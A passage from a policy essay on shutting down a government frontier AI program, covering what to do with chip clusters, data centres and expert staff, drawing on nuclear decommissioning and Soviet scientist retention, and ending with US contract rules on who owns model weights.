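Inspectors could delay a cluster's restart by removing the switches and cables that connect its servers and storing them in another country. Removing the large transformers would also delay it, since utilities often wait two years or more for new ones. But the government could move the chips to another data centre that has networking equipment and transformers, so the seals on the chips are the most important safeguard.

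### Converting the cluster to permitted work

Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could limit the speed of the links between chips, the rate of calculation or the numerical precision, so that clusters could run existing models but not train new ones. They consider limits on the links practical because, with current methods, training needs far more communication between chips than running a model does.

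Scher and Thiergart give the example of dividing a cluster into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but only a slow link to the outside. This limit would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to visit the site and keep monitoring it, but they would not need to see the operator's code.

A rough calculation shows the difference. A group of 128 chips might produce 200,000 tokens a second for its users. At four bytes per token, that takes 6.4 megabits per second. Now suppose several groups try to train a model with 500 billion parameters together, which is about as large a model as one group has the memory to train. After each update, every group has to send the others its proposed changes to the weights. At two bytes per parameter, this comes to one terabyte. The time needed for all the exchanges is

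communication time = number of exchanges × size of each exchange ÷ speed of the link

Over a link of 100 megabits per second, one exchange takes 22 hours. A training run may involve 100,000 updates, so the communication alone would take about 250 years.

But engineers are finding ways to train with less communication. They have trained much smaller models with only one exchange every 500 updates. If that worked here, the 250 years would shrink to about six months. Compressing each exchange to a quarter of its size would cut the time to about six weeks, and the limit would then barely slow the run. Reducing the link to 10 megabits per second would raise the time to about 15 months. The limit therefore has to stay close to what the permitted work needs, and inspectors would have to revise it as methods improve. Scher and Thiergart list progress in this kind of training as one of the main difficulties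 for verification.

Reinforcement learning is another weak point, because much of its computing is spent generating the model's attempts, which looks like running the model for customers. Slow links also don't stop people from running a dangerous model that already exists. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is doing nothing harmful. If officials closed the program because its model was dangerous, inspectors would need to know which models the converted cluster was running.

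A government could instead give the cluster to scientists for non-AI work such as weather simulation. Many simulations need 64-bit calculations, whereas AI training can use 8 or 16 bits. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit calculations per second, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate. The later B300 performs little more than one trillion. The government should therefore find out what the scientists could run on the cluster before promising it to them.

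### Why the treaty proposal keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues argue for keeping the chips mainly because people would otherwise lose the benefits of today's AI. Letting countries keep using chips also gives them a reason to join the treaty and accept inspectors.

They also think inspectors can keep track of the chips. Intelligence agencies can probably find any data centre with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents from its size and power supply. The team is unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their treaty would give governments 120 days to gather every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites and submit a register of the chips. Owners could keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are. If inspectors could not track the chips this way, the team sees physically destroying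 them as the only alternative with current technology.

The team concedes that a country with a working cluster could break the treaty quickly, but is optimistic that strong inspections and governments willing to enforce the rules would be enough. Gathering the chips in known places helps enforcement, because other countries would know which buildings to disable.

The weakest part of the argument for storing the chips under inspection is that detecting a violation may not stop it. Inspectors at Yongbyon detected North Korea's violation at once, but it still succeeded. A government that openly restarted its cluster would need about five months to retrain a frontier model, so other governments would have that long to agree on a response and carry it out. Attacking another nuclear power's data centres could start a war. Destroying the chips would give diplomats a year or more, but only in a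 country with few other chips to rent or seize. Elsewhere, destroying one program's cluster would be expensive and cause only a small delay.

### How a stored cluster ages

Chips stored in a dry, clean room wear out slowly. Some parts around them, such as batteries, seals and cooling fluid, deteriorate, and the manufacturer eventually stops updating the software. But the main change is that other people keep buying newer chips, so the stored ones become outdated.

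In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI computing capacity added each quarter was doubling about every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total in use will eventually grow at that rate too, and the data so far fit. Another Epoch AI estimate is that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest annual growth at 2.6 times.

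If a cluster goes into storage and the total keeps doubling every nine months, then after *t* years

share of world capacity = original share × 2^(−*t*/0.75)

| Years in storage | Share of world capacity | Time to retrain the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 145 days |
| 1 | 0.4% | 48 days |
| 2 | 0.16% | 16 days |
| 3 | 0.06% | 5 days |
| 5 | 0.01% | 14 hours |

The last column uses the retraining formula from earlier, with methods improving threefold a year. After three years the cluster's share of the world's computing has fallen to a sixteenth of what it was, but the cluster can reproduce the program's old model 27 times faster than on the day it closed, so the falling share can mislead. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk from older chips outside the inspection system comes from their absolute number rather than their share of the total.

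A stored cluster is most dangerous if all countries have stopped AI development under an agreement, which is the kind of agreement that would put it in storage. If other countries continue, a five-year-old cluster can produce only models far behind the frontier. If they have all stopped, its models may still be among the best anywhere. The cluster's share of the world's computing power would also shrink more slowly, because the proposed treaty allows limits on yearly chip production.

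Growth could also slow for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the additions grew about sixfold in 2023. It also found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

### Selling the chips

A government that cancelled its program to save money will want to sell quickly, before newer chips lower the price. Even at a third of their original price, 100,000 H100s would bring in more than $800 million. Before delivery, the program has to remove or wipe every storage drive and test the chips so that the buyer knows what works.

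Older chips are in strong demand. The Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee became the largest in the world in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. The computing power of the largest data centre has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, so a cluster of Colossus 1's original size would now be about a fifteenth as powerful as the leader. Yet Colossus 1 remains in use. Its user is Anthropic, a leading competitor of its owner, SpaceXAI.

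Some of the demand for used chips comes from buyers whom governments want to keep out. A chip that an American laboratory considers obsolete can be worth a great deal to someone who cannot legally buy a new one. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies specialised in repairing advanced Nvidia chips whose export to China the United States had banned. One company said it could repair up to 500 a month.

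Diverting chips does not take much ingenuity. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. It bought through front companies, and workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. At $25,000 each, that would be about 6,400 chips, enough to run 400 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The chips were not retired government stock, but used chips are no easier to trace than new ones, and a large sale to many small buyers would create thousands of trails to follow.

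Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and prior approval for any transfer of chips. Approval would normally be limited to sales among member countries. A government acting alone could achieve some of the same control by selling only to a few large buyers whose buildings it could inspect, or by leasing the chips to universities. A lease would give it the right to return each year and count the chips.

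Chips might one day report their own location. In a scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers messages from servers in known places, and the response time gives its maximum distance from each server. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else, and current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent extraction.

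### How governments have retired supercomputers

Governments have plenty of practice retiring supercomputers because they replace them every five to eight years, usually because the old machine costs too much to run. Roadrunner, which the Los Alamos laboratory used for nuclear weapons simulations, became the fastest computer in the world in 2008. By late 2012, a machine of almost the same speed needed half the electricity. Los Alamos switched Roadrunner off in March 2013, and researchers spent about a month experimenting on it before workers took it apart.

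Weapons laboratories destroy any parts that might still hold classified data, but civilian centres are freer to sell or donate their old machines. In 2024 the American government auctioned Cheyenne, a climate research machine in Wyoming with 8,064 processors, for $480,085. Cheyenne had cost tens of millions of dollars and had run for seven years. The listing warned that leaking cooling connectors had caused faults in the system, and the buyer had to arrange the removal. The University of Texas retired its Ranger machine in 2013 and sent some of the racks to South Africa, whose national computing centre shared them among universities in the region.

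The government wanted to keep the capability in each of these cases. Los Alamos already had Roadrunner's replacement running, and the centre in Wyoming had a faster machine in place before it sold Cheyenne. Nobody had to prove to a foreign government that the old processors would stay out of use. The record shows that agencies can wipe, dismantle and sell a large computer without much trouble, but it includes no tested way to track the parts afterwards.

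### Clusters that the program only rented

A program may own no chips. OpenAI, for example, relies on capacity rented from other companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

When a government cancels a program that used rented chips, it stops paying for them or pays a penalty to leave the contract early. The provider wipes the drives and rents the chips to another customer for other AI work, perhaps within days. The government saves money immediately, but it cannot shred or seal the chips because they belong to someone else. To restart the program, it needs only a new contract, provided that a company has 100,000 connected chips available. If all the large clusters are busy, the government could have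 to wait, outbid other customers or use emergency powers to take one over.

Ending a lease would do little to reassure a rival. To be sure that the program had not moved to another data centre, the rival's inspectors would need access to every large commercial data centre in the country. The government could buy the chips and destroy them, and American law would allow it to seize them if it paid fair compensation. But the company that owned them could spend the money on newer and faster chips. For rented clusters, rules that apply to all large data centres therefore matter more than what the government does with the particular chips it used.

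### The building and its power supply

The comparison with nuclear decommissioning is weakest for the site itself, because a data centre leaves no lasting contamination. Ordinary contractors know how to remove its batteries, generator diesel and cooling chemicals. Workers can empty the hall in weeks, and the next tenant can move in as soon as they finish.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee made a building more useful for AI by replacing the supercomputer inside it. The laboratory switched off Titan in August 2019 and sent it for recycling. It then strengthened the floor, enlarged the power and cooling systems, and installed Frontier in the same space. In 2022 Frontier became the first computer to pass a billion billion calculations per second on the standard test.

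At Rocky Flats, nobody was competing to reopen the factory, and the contamination forced the government to keep attending to the land. An empty data centre, by contrast, will face pressure to reopen. It has a grid connection that a new site might wait years for, and AI companies are the tenants most likely to pay for it. A finance ministry will want the rent, and a local government will want the jobs and taxes.

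If the closure is meant to make a restart slow, the government has to give up some of this value deliberately. It could return most of the grid connection to the utility, so that the site could no longer power a large cluster. It could also sell the building with a legal limit on its power use and a right of entry for inspectors. A later government could remove either restriction, but a new high-voltage connection takes years to build and is visible from the road.

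## What happens to the expert staff

A later government could refill an empty data centre with chips, but it would also need people who know how to train a large model on them. A government can't erase what these people know when it closes a program, and most of them soon look for another job. The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence on how quickly a country loses unused skills and whether governments can stop experts from taking their skills elsewhere.

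### Whether anyone could uninvent the bomb

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common claim that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons because the physics is in textbooks. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), argues that designing the weapons also takes tacit knowledge, which people have to pass on in person. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from written instructions, for example. If weapons designers stopped work for perhaps two generations and trained no successors, that knowledge would be lost. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of the work.

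The planners of the wartime Los Alamos laboratory underestimated how much work an atomic bomb would require beyond the physics. In 1942 the laboratory's future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about three experienced theorists and a similar number of younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb's design. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the unexpected work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

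Countries that tried to copy the American bomb also struggled. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of it. Soviet scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and they took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but the British still took five years to build a bomb. They had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 their program employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

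The United States had similar trouble after it opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. The new staff could read Los Alamos's documents, but their first two bombs failed in 1953, and one left its test tower standing. The comparison is limited because Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of fuel instead of copying a design that worked.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and that even the best computer programs left out important physics. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook on weapons design and given up. By one estimate, the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Many of those interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress how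 much their work depended on experience. But MacKenzie notes that the minority who supported a ban did not deny that experience mattered.

### Why lost skills cause delay

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi, says only that reinventing the bomb would be much harder than people commonly think. They acknowledge that a country starting again would know the bomb works, so it could skip many dead ends. Its engineers could learn relevant skills in nuclear power stations or by making conventional explosives, and it might settle for a crude bomb. The time past programs took also includes years spent producing uranium and plutonium, so it doesn't show how long the design work alone would take.

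In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis draws a more modest conclusion from much of the same history. A program that lacks tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but it is unlikely to stop. Dennis adds that engineers can build a skill into a machine. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does the work.

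From the mid-1970s, Iraq's nuclear weapons program collected published research, computer programs, vacuum furnaces and high-speed cameras, but by 1991 it still had no finished bomb design. Inspectors blamed a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed the reactor that was probably meant to supply the plutonium.

Some missing knowledge is quick to recover. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers whose uranium centrifuges kept breaking apart. They eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that were enough to unbalance a machine spinning at least 60,000 times a minute. Wearing fabric gloves solved the problem, but Iran had lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks finding the cause.

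### Fogbank

The United States lost and later relearned how to make Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. Workers made it in the 1980s, and the government later closed the plant. In 2000, officials decided to make it again for a refurbished version of the warhead, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret*.

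By the time the US nuclear weapons agency needed to make Fogbank, a warhead material, for refurbished warheads, it had largely lost the knowledge of how to do so. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* quotes the audit agency GAO, which found that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that "almost all staff with expertise on production had retired or left the agency." The agency had planned to finish the first refurbished warhead in September 2007, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*. Problems with Fogbank delayed it by at least a year and added $69 million to the cost.

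According to a later article in Los Alamos's own journal, one of the technical problems arose because the new plant purified an ingredient more thoroughly than the old one had, which removed an impurity that the material needed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have passed this on even if the agency had kept them all.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for arms reductions, blames bad management instead of lost expertise, because GAO mainly criticized the weapons agency for failing to carry out its plan for this risk. The agency replied, in a response the Center also published, that retirements had made a difficult job harder and that the new material was at least as good as the old. Both explanations can be true. Relearning how to make a single material took years in a country that still had its weapons laboratories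 and plenty of money, but it succeeded. That fits Dennis's view better than the stronger idea of uninvention.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its senior weapons scientists suddenly had little or no pay, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. Officials of the science centers described below estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists had worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

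In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which would pay weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The Russian parliament refused to consider the agreement, so the center could not begin work until March 1994, more than two years after the collapse. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, describe how a project won funding:

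1. A team of scientists wrote a proposal and sent it to their own government for approval.
2. The center checked the proposal's quality and how many weapons scientists would take part.
3. Each funding country reviewed the science and looked for anything that might help a weapons program.
4. The center's board voted, and the center paid the scientists directly into their bank accounts, free of tax.

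The United States once rejected a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have carried several warheads. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) puts the pay for a senior scientist at $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian worker earned about $4.

The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) reports that the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) had about 74,000 participants, 2,760 projects and more than $860 million in project spending since 1994. The center's own *Fact Sheet* says Russia alone benefited from about $1.5 billion, which presumably includes more than project grants.

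Most participants spent only part of their time on this work. GAO found that in 2000 American money paid for the work of about 6,500 senior scientists at the Moscow center and its sister center in Ukraine, between 9% and 22% of the estimated total. Three-quarters of them worked on the projects for four and a half months or less, which would have earned them roughly $2,000 at most. Auditors had no right to ask what they did for the rest of the year. The State Department also relied on the scientists' own governments to confirm that they had weapons experience. Four Russian military institutes that worked on biological weapons had never submitted a proposal.

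Russia eventually closed the center's Moscow office. President Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the center in August 2010, and the center moved to Kazakhstan in 2015, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Russia has since accused it of taking part in a biological weapons program. The center calls this patently false and points out that Russian officials had approved the projects in question.

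### Asking the scientists whether they would leave

Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tried to find out whether the grants made a difference. They surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes, and published the results in 2005. Half of the scientists had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. Ball presented the findings in a lecture summarised in Ball and Gerber's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

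About 21% of the Russian scientists surveyed were likely to consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among those without. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to consider moving. Past weapons work made no difference.

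The gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but it doesn't prove that the grants caused it. Scientists who won Western money may already have had better prospects at home or closer ties to Western colleagues. The survey measured only what people said they would consider, and a chemist could work in Iran without building weapons. The atomic energy ministry refused the team access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the nuclear weapons specialists whom the program most wanted to reach. The State Department program that paid for the grants also paid for the survey.

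### Whether the grants worked

The mass move to hostile states never happened. Alessi and Lehman credit the center, which they say allowed thousands of people to stay in their home countries on a living wage. Both had reason to think well of it, and Lehman later chaired its board. Carrigan doubts that the danger was ever what officials imagined, because countries that succeed in building nuclear weapons almost never recruit foreigners for important work. They send their own students abroad and bring them home. South Africa trained scientists this way in American and German laboratories. One of them, Waldo Stumpf, later planned the dismantling of its bombs. In 2003, Russia was training hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers while Western governments were still paying Russian ones not to leave.

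The Energy Department ran a similar grant program. When GAO recommended that the department reassess it, the department first refused, then carried out its own review. In October 2008 the energy secretary told Congress that paying former weapons scientists still served American interests.

The grants probably helped a little, especially in the worst years of the 1990s. They were cheap and gave foreign officials a reason to visit closed institutes. The survey's results suggest that they helped, but nobody can say how many scientists would have left without them.

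### The South African suppliers

South Africa's nuclear weapons program is one case in which expertise was sold after the program ended. In September 2004, more than a decade after the country dismantled its bombs, police found 11 shipping containers at an engineering works south of Johannesburg. The containers held equipment for feeding uranium gas into centrifuges and drawing it out again. Libya had ordered the equipment through the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to several countries.

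Prosecutors charged Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, whose engineering company had supplied the apartheid government's enrichment program. Both pleaded guilty and received suspended prison sentences. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Johan Meyer, the owner of the works, after he agreed to testify. The equipment was meant for Libya but never left South Africa, because Libya had given up its weapons program in December 2003.

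These men were contractors, not bomb designers, and they never had to emigrate. A program like the Moscow center, which looked for senior scientists in state institutes, would have missed them. A cancelled AI program has many people in the same position, such as the cloud company engineers who kept the program's cluster running.

### How many people an AI program needs

Building a frontier model takes a team larger than the 50 weapons designers but far smaller than the whole Manhattan Project. DeepSeek's V3 technical report lists about 200 contributors, and Meta's Llama 3 paper lists more than 500. Both lists include people whose skills are easy to replace. Probably far fewer people can plan a large training run and tell from early results whether it is going wrong, but no laboratory publishes a count.

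The number of people who share a skill matters because a skill disappears only when the last of them has gone. If each person has a chance *a* of leaving the field in any year, nobody replaces them, and *k* people have the skill, then

chance that nobody is left after *n* years = (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ)ᵏ

| People who have the skill | Chance it is gone after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 88% |
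| 5 | 12% | 52% |
| 50 | Almost none | About 0.2% |

If 10% of the expert staff leave each year, independently of one another, as assumed in the table, a program would soon lose knowledge that only one or two engineers have, such as the quirks of its cluster. General skill in training large models would weaken if everyone stopped practising, but it would survive for decades.

AI staff also learn faster than the weapons designers MacKenzie described, because they can try an idea on a small model and see the result within hours, while the designers had to wait for a nuclear test. DeepSeek built its models largely with young people trained in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of its researchers had never studied or worked abroad. Carrigan describes a similar pattern in nuclear programs. Preventing a country's own experts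 from leaving may do little to slow a rival with good universities.

AI researchers also publish a good deal of practical knowledge. Meta released the logbook of the team that trained its large model OPT-175B in the winter of 2021–22, which records dozens of restarts after crashes and the engineers' guesses about what caused them. The leading American companies now publish much less about their methods, so the most recent knowledge is concentrated in their staff.

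### Where the staff would go

An AI engineer may be able to find work at a rival laboratory nearby, whereas former Soviet scientists had to move to a poor or isolated country to sell their weapons skills. Rival laboratories use the same kinds of chips and much of the same software, so a new hire can be useful within weeks.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all of them. They stayed because Altman returned. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of another laboratory, Inflection AI, and paid the company about $650 million, largely for the right to use its models.

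A country that closes its program while others continue theirs may speed up its competitors, because researchers can bring the lessons of failed experiments to a new employer without taking any files. If the program closed because of a particular danger, the people who understand that danger best might end up working on a similar model elsewhere.

Under an international halt, by contrast, no legal employer would be training frontier models. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Staff could still run and adapt existing models, which would maintain some of their skills, as civilian nuclear power has maintained skills that are useful in weapons work.

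### What a government can do about it

A government can pay the staff, give them other work or limit what they do next. Each method has a different effect on how long it would take to restart the program.

| Tool | Main benefit | Main weakness | Effect on restart time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention pay | Experts have less reason to join a rival | It is expensive and has to continue | Short, because the team stays together |
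| Safety or applied work | Experts do something useful | The work keeps many of the same skills in practice | Fairly short |
| Secrecy duties | They protect recent, specific methods | Nobody can police what people remember | Little effect |
| Limits on employment | They keep experts from rivals for a time | Courts may reject them, and staff resent them | Longer, if people leave the field |
| Monitoring | It may reveal a secret restart | It intrudes on private lives | No direct effect, but more warning |

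Paying experts would cost more than it did in Russia, where the center in Moscow could offer five times the average wage for about $20 a day. Keeping 500 AI specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $500 million annually, and companies have reportedly offered a few leading researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Retention pay makes most sense for a short period and a small group, including the people needed to close the program.

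The government would still have to pay staff it moved to safety research, but it would get research in return. Anthropic did this on a small scale during its training delay. A rival might object that a team studying how large models behave could return to building them within a week. Applied work, such as adapting small models for hospitals, would cause staff to lose more of their specialised skills, but fewer experts would want to do this work.

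Secrecy duties work best for facts that can be written down, because investigators can look for copied files. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI hardware. They would have had a much harder case against someone who had only memorized the information. Secrecy can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. In 1979 the American government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. As MacKenzie recounts, the lawsuit confirmed some of the writer's guesses and encouraged others to gather and publish more information.

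Limits on where former staff can work may only need to last a short time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, much of what a researcher knows about the most efficient technique will be out of date within a year or two. Google DeepMind has reportedly required some staff in Britain to wait up to a year, on full pay, before joining a competitor. A paid wait is probably the most practical restriction, though it doesn't protect knowledge that stays useful for longer, such as how to organise a large team.

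Monitoring can be as simple as asking former staff to report a new job. Carrigan also recommends watching who enters a country to train, which the nuclear programs neglected. Scher and colleagues would check their research ban through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. The experience in Moscow suggests inspectors need to know how people spend all their working time, since GAO found that a funded project might take up only a few days of a scientist's year.

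### The case against restricting people

Unlike chips, staff have rights, and most of them will have done nothing wrong, since they took legal jobs doing work their government wanted. California, where many American AI researchers work, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave any country and allows national security exceptions only if they are necessary and provided for by law. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it.

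Much AI knowledge is ordinary mathematics and programming, so a speech restriction broad enough to cover everything that might help a restarted program could stop people from teaching a university course. It could also hide wrongdoing, because inspectors will rely on staff to report a hidden copy of the weights, and staff who fear a lawsuit will keep quiet. Any secrecy agreement should explicitly allow staff to talk to inspectors.

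Supporters of restrictions can answer that governments already limit what some people do with dangerous knowledge. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld a contract that required Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing for review. The court also let the government take the profits from a book he had published without permission. Supporters can also point to Ball and Gerber's survey, in which most of the Russian scientists approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

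Whether limits on former staff are justified depends largely on consent. Frank Snepp signed his CIA secrecy agreement before he saw any secrets. A government that imposes new limits on the day it cancels a program is changing the terms after the work is done, and it should expect lawsuits and departures. It would be fairer to write the limits into contracts when people join, apply them only to those with access to the most dangerous work, set an end date and pay for the lost income. A year's paid leave for a few dozen people is much easier to defend than travel bans or lifelong limits, which face the strongest objections.

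### When models have the know-how too

In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to putting human expertise into intelligent machines. Programmers then mostly had to write rules down, and nobody could write down rules for good judgement. Today's models learn from examples. An AI agent that has read years of a laboratory's code, error messages and experiment records may pick up habits that the laboratory's engineers never stated. The agent also leaves a written record of everything it tries, including the kind of work that once survived only in people's memories.

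According to figures OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, a job that depends heavily on experience, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

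The figures do not show that a model could replace the team. They cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and a person had to decide what was worth doing and recognise which results were wrong. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row and each had a 46% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten without help would be about 1 in 2,400. Experts can catch the failures and try again, but a new team might not know which results to trust. The figures also do not cover work that takes months, or show how well the agents would do at a laboratory where nobody had trained a frontier model before.

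Even so, an agent that can do part of the work would shorten a restart. A government that has dispersed its staff but kept its model can use the model to explain the old code to new recruits, monitor their training runs and repeat earlier experiments. The earlier estimate of two years or more to build a new team was based on people doing this work themselves. How much time the model would save is uncertain, because a government whose staff lack the skill to use it may get less from it than expected, as Iraq did from the machines it bought. But the saving will grow if agents keep improving as they did between March and October.

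Copying makes the difference larger, because an expert can work for only one employer at a time, while a large cluster can run hundreds of copies of a model at once. Deleting the program's own model would not remove this help if the new team could rent or download a similar one. Dispersing the staff will therefore probably delay a restart by less each year, unless an agreement also limits what existing models may do.

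Such a limit would be harder to check than a ban on human research. If a few people could direct hundreds of AI agents, inspectors would have fewer witnesses to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers, so they would have to rely more on records of how the chips had been used.

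## Who carries out the closure, and in what order

A private company often owns the chips and the records of how staff used them. A government that worked with outside laboratories therefore has to find out what it owns and what it may do with the rest before it can close the program. American law is a useful example because the leading AI companies are American and the government's standard contract terms are public.

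### Who owns the weights, chips and code

No general law determines who owns a model that a company trains for the state. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that the company's rights depend on how the agency bought the work, the type of contract and its terms. Most purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Agencies can also sign "other transaction" agreements, which are largely exempt from that regulation and let the two sides negotiate the terms. The Pentagon used one in June 2025 for a prototype project with OpenAI worth up to $200 million.

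| Asset | Likely owner | What the government can do at closure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights a contractor trained for the program | The contractor, with broad rights for the government | Use and copy them, if the contract required delivery |
| A company's existing model | The company | Stop using it |
| A version fine-tuned for the government | Whichever party the contract names | Order its deletion, if the government owns it |
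| Rented chips | The cloud company | Stop paying for them |
| Chips bought under a contract that repays the contractor's costs | Usually the government | Keep, move, sell or destroy them |
| Jointly written code | Both parties | Keep using it, but not make the partner delete it |

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 27.4 - Rights in Data and Copyrights*, the government gets unlimited rights in data that a contractor first produces under an ordinary contract. Model weights probably count as data, since the definition covers recorded information in any form. But the right to use the weights does not by itself let the government make the contractor delete its own copy. The data clause also doesn't specify what the contractor must deliver, so the government could hold unlimited rights in weights it never received.

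Defence contracts follow separate rules, set out in *Part 227* of DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the regulation. The DFARS clause *Rights in Technical Data—Other Than Commercial Products or Commercial Services* (2023) defines software to include source code and algorithms but not databases. An older version, *Rights in technical data—Noncommercial items* (2014), defines a database as a collection of data in a form that a computer can process. A file of weights fits that definition, but it also functions as a program. Lawyers could argue that it is either a database or software, so a contract should mention weights by name.

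The government usually gets far fewer rights when it buys a commercial product, typically only those in the seller's standard licence (Cooley GO, a law firm's site for start-ups). A product developed mainly for a government program does not count as commercial (JD Supra). A laboratory therefore gives up more rights by training a new model for the state than by adapting one it already sells.

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, worked on how to divide an adapted model between the government and the contractor. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered custom changes to AI systems. The law firm Jenner & Block read it as giving the government any model fine-tuned under the contract, while the contractor kept the base model. A June revision kept that division and added that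 contractors need not disclose their weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractor would also have to delete the custom version when the contract ended and certify the deletion, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026). The first draft extended deletion to backups and derived material (Subject to Inquiry, 2026).

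Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause on October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19 with further changes that industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Even the strictest draft would do little to close a frontier program, because most of a fine-tuned model's ability comes from the base model, which the contractor keeps.

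Ownership of the training data matters too. The lawyers Evans and Conroy point out that a government with rights in a good dataset can build its own model without the contractor's code. A contractor that keeps the dataset can likewise build a model after the government has deleted everything else.

Code with several authors is the hardest to withdraw. Under American copyright law, each joint owner can use the work and license it without the other owners' consent, as long as they share the profits. Code written entirely by federal employees has no American copyright, so anyone who obtains it lawfully can use it.

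### Ending a contract for the government's convenience

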